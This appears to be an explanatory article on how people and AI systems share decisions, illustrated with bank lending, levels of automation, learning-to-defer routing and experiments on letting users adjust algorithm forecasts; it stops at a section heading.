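# Shared responsibility between people and AI in decisions, and its effect on user satisfaction and trust

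## What is shared when people and machines decide together

In artificial intelligence (AI), shared responsibility means that a person and an automated system both contribute to a decision, and people or organisations answer for it. Examples include a doctor who reads a scan with the help of software and a recruiter who interviews the candidates a program ranked highest. The alternative is full automation, in which the system decides and acts without a person advising on, approving or correcting individual decisions. A common reason to keep a person involved is the hope that users and the public will be happier with the decisions and trust them more.

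### The work, the say and the answerability

A bank might use AI to help decide loan applications. The software collects an applicant's income and payment history, estimates the probability of repayment, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer then opens the file and signs. If the applicant complains, someone at the bank has to reply.

The bank has divided three things here. The first is the work of collecting, calculating and checking that leads up to the decision. The second is the say over the outcome, meaning whose view prevails when the officer and the software disagree. The third is answerability, meaning who must explain the decision, correct it if it was wrong and bear the consequences. A bank can divide each of these differently. Its software may do nearly all the work while the officer keeps the final say. Or the officer may interview the applicant, enter the data and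 deliver the rejection but have no say in the outcome, because the bank forbids approvals below a fixed score.

A dispute over a loan shows how calculating a result can be separated from making the formal decision and from explaining it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out the facts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. When OQ asked for the data behind her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and replied that its customers made the decisions. A case note on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, adds that a bank employee made the final refusal. OQ could not get a full explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank, because SCHUFA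 would not give one and a bank in that position generally does not have the information.

The CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits such decisions unless a listed exception applies and safeguards are in place. DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data protection authority extended this reasoning to AI recommendations in general, which could also count as decisions if they play a significant role. The ruling concerns duties under data protection law and does not settle who would have to compensate an applicant for a wrongful refusal.

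In a conceptual paper of November 2026, ten researchers drew similar distinctions for AI at work. According to *Tool or Team-Mate*, a news item from the German research centre RC Trust, the paper separates what a system does, what role and accountability it ought to have, and how people experience it. Staff may come to treat an assistant as a colleague, but that does not make it able to take on a colleague's legal duties.

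### Four senses of "responsible"

Even when everyone agrees that the loan officer is "responsible", they may mean different things.

Causal responsibility is how much of the outcome is due to what the person did rather than to the system. Suppose an officer handles 1,000 applications and signs every recommendation the software makes without opening a file. Without the officer, all 1,000 applicants would get the same answer, so the officer's causal responsibility is zero. A colleague who reads the files and reverses 40 recommendations has changed 40 outcomes. Counting reversals is only a rough guide, though, because an officer who reads every file carefully and agrees with the software each time also reverses none.

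Felt responsibility is how far a person regards the outcome as their own doing. The officer who signs everything might feel responsible for the refusals, or might attribute them to the computer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses a related but broader idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, a "sense of responsibility" that includes anticipating how one's actions will affect others. The article describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Respondents accepted responsibility overall, yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. These findings concern stated intentions rather than behaviour at the wheel, but they give some reason to doubt that telling people they are responsible will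 make them step in.

Blame is a judgement by others that someone deserves criticism for what happened. Legal liability is an enforceable duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. Our signing officer may well get the blame, because the refusal letter carries the officer's name, while the bank would more likely pay any damages. Either way, the officer answers for decisions that the software in effect made. The engineers who set the score threshold have shaped thousands of refusals, but the people refused will probably never learn who they are. Experiments can show whom people actually blame.

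### Deciders, delegators and affected people

The loan officer is a decider, a person who works with the system to reach the decision. The applicant is an affected person, someone the decision is about, who usually does not operate the system. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have made another role common, the delegator, who hands one of their own tasks to an agent. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to find a cheap loan and apply for it is a delegator, and also becomes an affected person once the bank starts to process the application.

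A design that suits one of these people can annoy another. If the bank lets its officers overrule the score, they may like the discretion, or dislike it because they might later have to defend any loan they approved against the software's advice. An applicant with an irregular income may be glad to be able to explain it to someone, while an applicant who expects prejudice from loan officers may prefer the formula. The bank therefore learns very little about its applicants from a survey showing that its officers are content. An agent that asks permission at every step leaves the shopkeeper in charge but uses up the time it was supposed to save.

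### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Much of the research starts from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, still count this among the most commonly cited definitions. They also report an objection from philosophers, who hold that real trust requires the trusted party to have good will or respond to moral commitments, so people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and that this is worth studying even if it rests on a conceptual mistake.

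Reliance is the act of following a system's output or handing it the task. Lee and See described a sequence that runs from beliefs about the system, to the attitude of trust, to an intention and then an action. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort seems to outweigh the benefit. Heavy workload can also lead people to rely on a system they do not trust, so a bank whose officers accept 98 per cent of the software's recommendations cannot conclude that they trust it. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which people from several cultures said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Studies of stated trust and studies of observed reliance may therefore produce different results for the same system.

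Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust beyond the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust below them distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also consider how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If the score predicts well only for salaried staff, an officer who trusts it equally for the self-employed may have about the right level of trust on average but the wrong level for nearly every file.

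Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. A loan applicant can believe that a bank's score predicts default correctly and still think it wrong for the bank to judge people that way.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. A loan officer with this aversion would ignore a score that predicts repayment better than they do, perhaps after seeing it fail once. Everett and colleagues note that trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy.

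Automation bias is the opposite failing, in which a person follows the system's output instead of checking for themselves, even when the output is wrong. For example, a loan officer might approve a loan because the score is high, although the payslip in the file is an obvious forgery, or miss the forgery because the software didn't flag it.

Satisfaction is how pleased a person is with the process, the outcome or the system, and studies differ in which of these they measure. At the bank, an applicant may think the procedure was fair but be miserable about the refusal, and an officer may like the software but resent having to sign for its output. If a study measures satisfaction only among people who got their loans, much of the satisfaction it measures will be relief at being approved.

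### Where the idea came from

Engineers and psychologists were dividing tasks between people and machines long before AI was used to score loan applicants. In 1951 a group of ten American psychologists under Paul Fitts advised the US authorities on air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists what people and machines each did better at the time, under the heading "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines".

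| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
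| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists added that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. A textbook in O'Reilly's online library now calls the 1951 list obviously out of date, since modern sensors and computers outperform people in several of its categories. Credit scoring, for example, uses the records of past borrowers to infer how a new one will behave. This is inductive reasoning, which the list assigned to people.

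Other critics object to the comparison itself. De Winter and Dodou (2011) review their objections in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The list leaves out motivation, job satisfaction and the organisation around the worker, and it treats people and machines as rivals for each task when they might complement each other. Some researchers add that automating a task does more than replace a human weakness, because it also creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who remain. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a simple approximation of why automation happens, which is that machines take over where they perform better. That may explain what a bank automates, but not whether officers or applicants will be pleased.

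A less famous part of the 1951 report has held up better. Fitts and the other psychologists argued that people are poor at monitoring machines, because long stretches with little to do leave them bored and inattentive. They added that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. An officer whose only job is to approve recommendations that are nearly always right is in the position they warned against.

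By the 1970s computers could carry out short stretches of a task unaided, and researchers began to study supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal, the machine works on its own for a while under restricted conditions, and the person watches, steps in or gives new instructions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined this for remotely operated underwater vehicles, when divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and fully independent robots were not available. Researchers in this field distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task over to the other. Later scales of levels of automation also drew on this work.

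In cloud computing, the phrase "shared responsibility model" refers to a contractual division of security duties between a provider and its customer, not to decisions made jointly by people and machines. Typically the provider protects the data centres and hardware, and the customer looks after its own data, passwords and access settings.

When people and machines make decisions jointly, the question is whether sharing produces more satisfaction and trust than full automation, for whom, and with what drawbacks. Higher trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. The drawbacks may be loan decisions that a loan officer gets wrong and the software would have got right, hours spent on approvals, or blame for someone who had no real influence on the decision.

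## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a system

A bank that wants both software and loan officers involved in lending has to decide what each does. It could let the software suggest and the officer choose, let the software issue loans unless the officer objects, or divide the applications between them. Engineers began to catalogue such options in the 1970s, at first as points on a single scale.

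### Ten levels of automation

In their 1978 report on underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels. In condensed form they are:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
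5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should hear about it.
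10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a loan officer is away from the desk, no loans go through at level 5 and every loan goes through at level 6. From level 7 up, the person can no longer stop an individual action, so these levels all count as full automation. They differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

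In the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The 1978 report never presented them as design guidance, although critics have faulted them for not providing it. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took them.

### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the decision process into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high. The model can therefore describe a bank that automates one part of a decision completely and another part not at all, which a single scale cannot do.

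Suppose one bank uses software to collect an applicant's payment history and calculate the probability of repayment. An officer then weighs the case and decides, and the software sends the letter and transfers the money. At a second bank, officers gather the information and deliver the result, but software calculates the score and decides by applying a fixed cut-off. Both banks might describe their lending as half automated. Applicants at the second bank spend more time talking to a person, but only the officer at the first bank can change the outcome.

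Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage by first considering how it affects the people involved. Automation can change their mental workload and awareness of the situation, make them complacent, and let their skills decay. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

It is less certain whether the model predicts behaviour in a working control room. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of constrained, artificial tasks. The stages are still useful for describing a design precisely,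 even if they do not predict how well it will work.

### Eight designs

Most shared arrangements use one of eight designs, or several of them together.

| Design | Who acts | Who can stop it | If nobody responds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System advises, person decides | Person | Person | No decision | Person follows wrong advice |
| Person decides first, then sees advice | Person | Person | No decision | Person sticks to a poor first judgement |
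| System proposes, person confirms | System, after approval | Person, by withholding approval | Nothing happens and cases pile up | Approval becomes a reflex |
| System acts unless vetoed | System | Person, until the deadline | The action goes ahead | Nobody looks in time |
| Person adjusts the output within limits | System, using the adjusted output | Person, but only as far as the limits allow | The original output stands, unless the designer makes it wait | The limits are too tight to correct a serious error |
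| Set weights average the two judgements | System, using the average | Neither alone, unless the weights allow it | The designer must choose between waiting and using the system's judgement alone | The average counts the same evidence twice |
| A rule routes each case to one or the other | Whoever receives the case | Usually only whoever receives the case | The system finishes its cases and the person's cases queue | The case goes to the worse decider |
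| Person sets rules for when the system may act alone | System inside the rules, person outside them | Person, by changing the rules | The system keeps acting inside the rules | A case arises that the rules did not foresee |

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

When a system advises, the loan officer opens the file, sees "82 per cent likely to repay", considers it along with everything else, and decides. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this by far the most popular way of combining people and AI. Its main danger is automation bias.

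Probabilities are calibrated if, out of 100 applicants who score 82 per cent, about 82 repay. The experiments that Nalisnick and colleagues review give little support to calibrating the displayed probabilities as a remedy. In one, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people tended to do better when the system's confidence was overstated or understated. In another, by Cao and colleagues, confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer the theoretical explanation that the person often has information that the system lacks. A score can be right on average for all applicants with a given file and still fit badly with what the officer has learned about one of them.

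A bank can instead have the officer record a judgement before the score appears. The officer reads the file, enters a rating, sees the system's rating and then confirms or revises the first one. This leaves a record of what the officer thought unaided, so the bank can measure how much the advice changed. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (advice − first rating)

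Suppose the officer first rates an applicant at 60, the system's rating is 80 and the officer settles on 65. The officer has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the system's rating, so the weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. If the first rating equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

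Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, used this procedure with 181 people who played a team leader filling a vacancy. Each rated three fictional applicants, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and gave a final rating. Participants who had no control over the recommendation gave it an average weight of only 0.06. The average was 0.33 among those who were told that an experienced colleague had verified the system's recommendations. A third group, who could set the system's priorities, averaged 0.30, but the difference from 0.06 did not meet the study's corrected threshold for significance.

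Participants varied widely around these averages. In the group that averaged 0.06, the standard deviation was 0.64, which is possible only if some participants moved away from the advice or overshot it. The recommendations were also scripted, so the priorities that participants set had no effect on them. Still, all the averages were low, and Zysk and colleagues note that earlier studies found more influence when the advice came before the person's judgement. A bank that asks its officers to judge a case before seeing the advice should expect them to be more independent, but also to make less use of good advice.

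### Approval and veto

When the system proposes and the person confirms, the software prepares the complete decision, including the letter and the payment, and the officer presses a button to release it. This takes less time than plain advice, where the officer still has to put the decision together, but it also makes it easy to approve without reading. If the officer falls behind, applicants wait, and approval may come too late for those who need the money urgently.

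A veto reverses the default, so the system acts unless a person objects. For example, the software announces that it will pay out at five o'clock, and the officer can object until then. Sheridan and Verplank specified "plenty of time" for the person to step in, which the design depends on. An officer who has 300 announcements to read by five o'clock has no realistic chance to use the veto.

Some remotely operated robots ask their operator for advice when they are unsure how to proceed, and continue with their original plan if the operator doesn't answer. Robotics researchers began developing this approach in 1999. It keeps a robot from standing idle because of a poor radio link, but it also means the robot may follow a plan it was unsure about.

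The default can differ between actions. A bank's fraud software can freeze a suspicious card at once and let an employee lift the freeze, because a wrongly frozen card is usually a nuisance the bank can fix. The software can wait for approval before permanently closing the customer's account.

### Adjusting and averaging

The system can produce a number that the person may adjust within limits. A loan officer, for example, might be free to raise or lower the predicted probability of repayment by five percentage points. The officer can then use local knowledge, such as a new contract the applicant has just signed, but cannot depart far from the score. Users tend to rate a system better when they have even slight control of this kind. The limits cause trouble when the system is badly wrong. Suppose the score is 85, the bank lends at 75 or above, and the officer notices that the payslip is forged.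 Taking off five points leaves the score at 80, so the applicant still gets the loan. A bank that sets limits therefore also needs a way for officers to take a case out of the procedure.

Averaging gives the person a fixed share of the result. The officer and the system each estimate the probability of repayment, and the bank combines the estimates:

final estimate = w × system's estimate + (1 − w) × officer's estimate

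Here w is the weight on the system's estimate, between 0 and 1. With w = 0.7, a system estimate of 80 per cent and an officer's estimate of 40 per cent combine to give 68 per cent. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice gives the same equation, but an officer who receives advice chooses the weight for each applicant, perhaps without noticing, while under averaging the bank fixes it beforehand.

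Often the person gives only a verdict, such as "will default", and no percentage. Nalisnick and colleagues examine a method by Kerrigan and colleagues for this situation. It uses the person's track record and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the system puts the chance of default at 30 per cent and the officer says "will default". The officer has given that verdict for 80 per cent of past borrowers who defaulted and 10 per cent of those who repaid. Multiplying the system's probability of each outcome by the matching rate gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for default and 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 for repayment. The combined probability of default is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent.

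The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the applicant really repaid, the officer's verdict is unrelated to the system's score. If the same late payment in the file affects both, the formula counts it twice. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this assumption fails as the system approaches the best possible prediction, and the combined probabilities then become increasingly miscalibrated. They also proved that this method and a more general one can preserve the system's calibration but not the person's, partly because a verdict of "will default" does not show how certain the officer was.

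Averaging can still work well in practice. Wright and colleagues combined volunteers' classifications with a neural network's to identify images of supernovae. But Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that, even when every contributor gives calibrated probabilities, no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining them is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst contributor.

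### Routing each case to the person or the system

A bank can have either a person or the system judge each case, instead of combining judgements from both. Online platforms moderate content this way, with software removing obviously forbidden posts and human moderators handling ambiguous ones.

In early work on this problem, the system passed a case to a person whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how accurate the person is. Their example is a system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The system is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. In their alternative, "learning to defer", the system uses past cases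 to learn when it does better than the person and when it does worse. They also argued that, for fairness, the system should hand over fewer of a group's cases if the doctor is more biased against that group than the system is.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the rule on a firmer mathematical footing. With the cost of the person's time included, it is to send a case to the person when

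E[ℓ(Y, h(x)) | x] > E[ℓ(Y, M) | x] + c(x)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the information the system has about the case, such as the applicant's income and payment history.
- Y is the correct answer, which nobody knows yet: whether the applicant would repay.
- h(x) is the system's answer, calculated from x.
- M is the person's answer, which may draw on information that is not in x.
- ℓ is the loss, meaning the harm that an answer does given the truth. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but a bank could measure it in euros.
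- E[… | x] is the average over all cases that look the same to the system.
- c(x) is the cost of asking the person about this case, in the same units as the loss.

A case goes to the person when the system's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time. Suppose a wrong decision costs a bank €2,000 and an officer's review costs €40. For one type of applicant, the system is right 70 per cent of the time and officers 85 per cent. The expected losses are €600 for the system and €300 for the officer. Adding the review brings the officer's total to €340, which is still less than €600, so the case goes to the officer. For another type, the system is right 97 per cent of the time and officers 98 per cent. The system's expected loss is €60, while the officer's is €40 plus €40 for the review, so the system keeps the case even though the officer is slightly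 more accurate.

Mozannar and Sontag estimate these percentages from past cases for which they have the file, the expert's answer and the correct answer. They add "defer" to the system's possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every past case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases where the expert was right. They proved that a system that perfectly minimises this training objective follows the version of the rule above that counts only errors and ignores the expert's time. They also recommend training the predictor and the router together. A simple predictor that has to cover all applicants may do badly on every group, but if it can leave the self-employed to a capable officer, it can specialise in everyone else.

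Later work has mostly refined the cost term. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) attaches a consultation fee to each expert, so asking is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with several experts whose costs may include delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers reviewers who can handle only so many cases, so the cost of sending them another depends on how busy they already are.

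When routing leaves a case with the system, no person takes part in that decision. A bank can truthfully say that its officers and its software share the work even if the software alone decides nine applications in ten.

### Where the routing rule goes wrong

The formula averages over cases that look the same to the system. Two applicants may have identical files, while the officer knows that one of them works at a factory that is about to close. The router cannot distinguish them, so it sends either both to the officer or neither. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a router needs considerable detail about where each side is better, that it needs more as the person's expertise grows, and that this requirement becomes impossible to meet when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. This is a problem because such information is one of the best reasons to involve a person.

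The standard rule also treats a person's accuracy as fixed, although people get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a router that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases when performance drops. It beat ordinary routing on three tasks, though with simulated experts. In practice, a router would get information about the expert only from the cases it sends, often after a delay. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that each case sent to the expert increases the fatigue that affects the next one.

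The mix of cases people receive can also affect their accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that routers send rare types of case to people far more often than common ones. In a set of chest X-rays where the rare class made up about 3 per cent of the training data, three routers sent people roughly a tenth of all cases but 38 to 48 per cent of the rare class. The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images each. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more balanced set. The researchers suspect that participants began to doubt correct answers because the same answer kept coming up, as students do in a multiple-choice test, but they describe this analysis as exploratory.

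When a system leaves a decision to a person, that alone may influence what the person decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The software made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. For conditions the software predicted wrongly, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw the predictions. Withholding these predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then failed to treat conditions that needed treatment more often than they did without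 AI, although they had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to select what to withhold, which no hospital could do, so a system in real use would probably perform worse.

An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), had more favourable results. People did better when they knew that the system had deferred, and worse when they also saw its prediction. The paper warns that these results may not carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise, and the clinicians' experience supports this warning. Some evidence also suggests that routing can please the people who do the work. Pesenti and colleagues cite a study by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people who received the cases a system had deferred felt more capable and more satisfied with the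 task than those who received a random selection.

### Standing rules

Finally, a person can decide in advance when the system may act alone. A bank's credit committee might let the software approve any loan under €3,000 if the predicted probability of repayment is above 95 per cent, and require an officer for everything else, including every refusal. A shopkeeper might let an AI agent reorder stock up to €200 a week. This resembles routing, except that a person writes the rule and can explain it to a customer or change it. A router that has learned its rule from data may divide the cases more accurately but be much harder to explain.

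Either the person or the system can also decide when to switch the automation on or off. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a study from North Carolina State University, distinguishes between giving this authority to the operator, giving it to the computer, and dividing it so that each can make suggestions for the other to approve. Earlier research found that the choice affects performance, workload and how well operators know what is going on.

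Standing rules take little time once they exist, but the people who wrote them may never see the resulting cases and so may miss problems. For example, a customer can take out three loans of €2,900, each under the threshold. A threshold that the committee set in good years also stays in force after the town's main employer has closed.

### Choosing a design

The time available for a decision rules out some designs outright. If a decision has to be made within a second, nobody can confirm or veto it, so people can only contribute by setting the rules beforehand. If there are days, the bank can have the officer judge the case first and see the system's advice afterwards. The officer's workload also matters, because an approval step that works for 20 cases a day may become a reflex at 400.

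The choice also depends on whether the bank can undo the action. A veto is acceptable when the bank can reverse the result of a missed objection the next morning, but it is a poor choice for selling someone's house. For irreversible actions, the safer default is normally to do nothing without approval. But inaction can be irreversible too. For example, an automatic brake that waited for the driver's consent would act too late to be useful.

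High stakes justify spending more on each decision. Under the routing rule, if a wrong answer costs €200,000 instead of €2,000, even a one-point advantage in accuracy is worth €2,000, far more than the €40 cost of a review. But if the system is more accurate than the person, higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the decision to the system, at least as far as accuracy is concerned.

The bank should compare the officer's accuracy with the system's for each type of case, since an overall average can mislead. If the officer is better with the self-employed and the system with salaried staff, routing or a standing rule can use both strengths. If the two are about equally good but make different mistakes, averaging is more promising. If the system is better on every type of case and the officer has no additional information, adding the officer's judgement is likely to make the decisions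 worse, and the bank needs some other reason to do it, such as the applicants' trust.

The choice also depends on what information the officer and the system each have. When the officer regularly learns things that are not in the file, advice is better than routing, because the officer sees every case and can use that knowledge. When the system has broader information, such as data on thousands of past borrowers, its estimate should reach the officer in some form. Sometimes the bank can obtain the missing information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that screens transactions for fraud and can pay for the account's recent history or a report on the customer's device. For a given prediction model, the extra information is worth buying only if the gain in expected accuracy covers its fee.

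## Letting users adjust or overrule the system's answer

Users can feel differently about two designs that divide the work in nearly the same way. A loan officer may readily accept a score when free to adjust it by a few points, but resent the same score when the bank forbids any change. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which only some participants could alter an algorithm's forecasts. All the participants were making the decisions themselves, so the results do not show how a loan applicant would feel about an officer's power to adjust the score.

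### Forecasting students' test results

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers had found earlier that most people will use an algorithm whose record they do not know. Once people had watched it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. Almost every useful forecasting tool makes mistakes, so this reluctance could affect nearly all of them. The researchers wanted to know whether people would tolerate mistakes they had a chance to correct.

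In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. An estimate of 70 meant that the student had done better than about 70 per cent of test-takers. Participants had nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model that analysts had built from data on thousands of others. They were told that the model used only the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was no more than five percentiles, and $1 less for each additional five percentiles of error.

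Before they began, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own for all 20 students. Depending on their group, those who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged, could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, or could overrule 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group did not have to choose, and saw every forecast and used it as they liked. The second study repeated the task with 816 online workers and varied how much they could change the forecasts.

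| Study | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| First | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

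In both studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model. Their adjustments often reduced its accuracy, but ignoring the model would have reduced accuracy much more.

### Why the size of the change matters

If people wanted to adjust the model to correct its errors, a limit of 2 percentiles should have attracted far fewer of them than a limit of 10. By a rough calculation, a participant who always knew in which direction the model was wrong, and always moved the forecast by the full 2 percentiles, could reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best. The second study paid 50 cents for an average error of up to five percentiles and 10 cents less for each further five, so both averages would earn 20 cents. With a limit of 10, the same participant could reduce the error to 7.5 at best and earn 40 cents.

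Participants were almost as willing to choose the model when the limit on adjusting its forecasts was smaller, and the differences between the three limits could easily have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast but did not particularly want more.

The size of people's adjustments supports this reading. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5.00 on average. If people had wanted to make specific corrections of about that size, those limited to 2 percentiles should have used the full 2 nearly every time. Instead, they moved forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average, about two-thirds of the limit.

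This result is attractive for a bank because it suggests that officers will accept a score if they are allowed to change it slightly. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that they tried only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a limit of 1 might have put people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more. They also could not rule out a small effect of the limit's size within that range. Participants made their choice before they had used the model with the limit in place, so none of them had yet been in the position of an officer who finds a forged payslip but can take only two points off the score.

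### Satisfaction with the process

People can choose to rely on a model they dislike, so the third study measured satisfaction. Its 818 participants, all online workers, could not choose their method for the first 10 forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change it freely. Before learning how well they had done, all of them rated their satisfaction with the process from 1 to 5.

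People who could change the forecasts were clearly more satisfied than people who could not. The test statistics and group sizes imply a gap of slightly more than half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Satisfaction did not differ noticeably between people who had a limit on their changes and people who did not. Although those who could make changes were more satisfied, they were not significantly more confident that the process had performed well.

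This comes close to a direct comparison between sharing and full automation, because in the first group the model alone determined every forecast. But the people in that group only looked at the model's figure for each student and made no forecasts of their own, so part of their dissatisfaction may have come from boredom or from feeling that they had no reason to be there. The ratings also came from one short session of paid online work, in which nobody had to defend a forecast to a customer or a manager.

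The participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for 10 more forecasts. In every group, more than 80 per cent chose to use the model in some way, most often by combining it with their own judgement. Thirty per cent of the people who had been able to change the forecasts now chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to. Having had some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these people had come to think better of the model relative to themselves. They add that the difference may also have arisen because the other group had made no forecasts in the first round, and so had no evidence of how poor their own might be.

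A supplementary experiment with 2,014 people suggests that the wish for control has little to do with algorithms themselves. Some participants could use another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust a forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the other person from 21 to 41 per cent. The two increases did not differ significantly. People may dislike committing to any set of forecasts, whether from a person or a model, when they expect some of them to be wrong.

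### A replication with bicycle rentals

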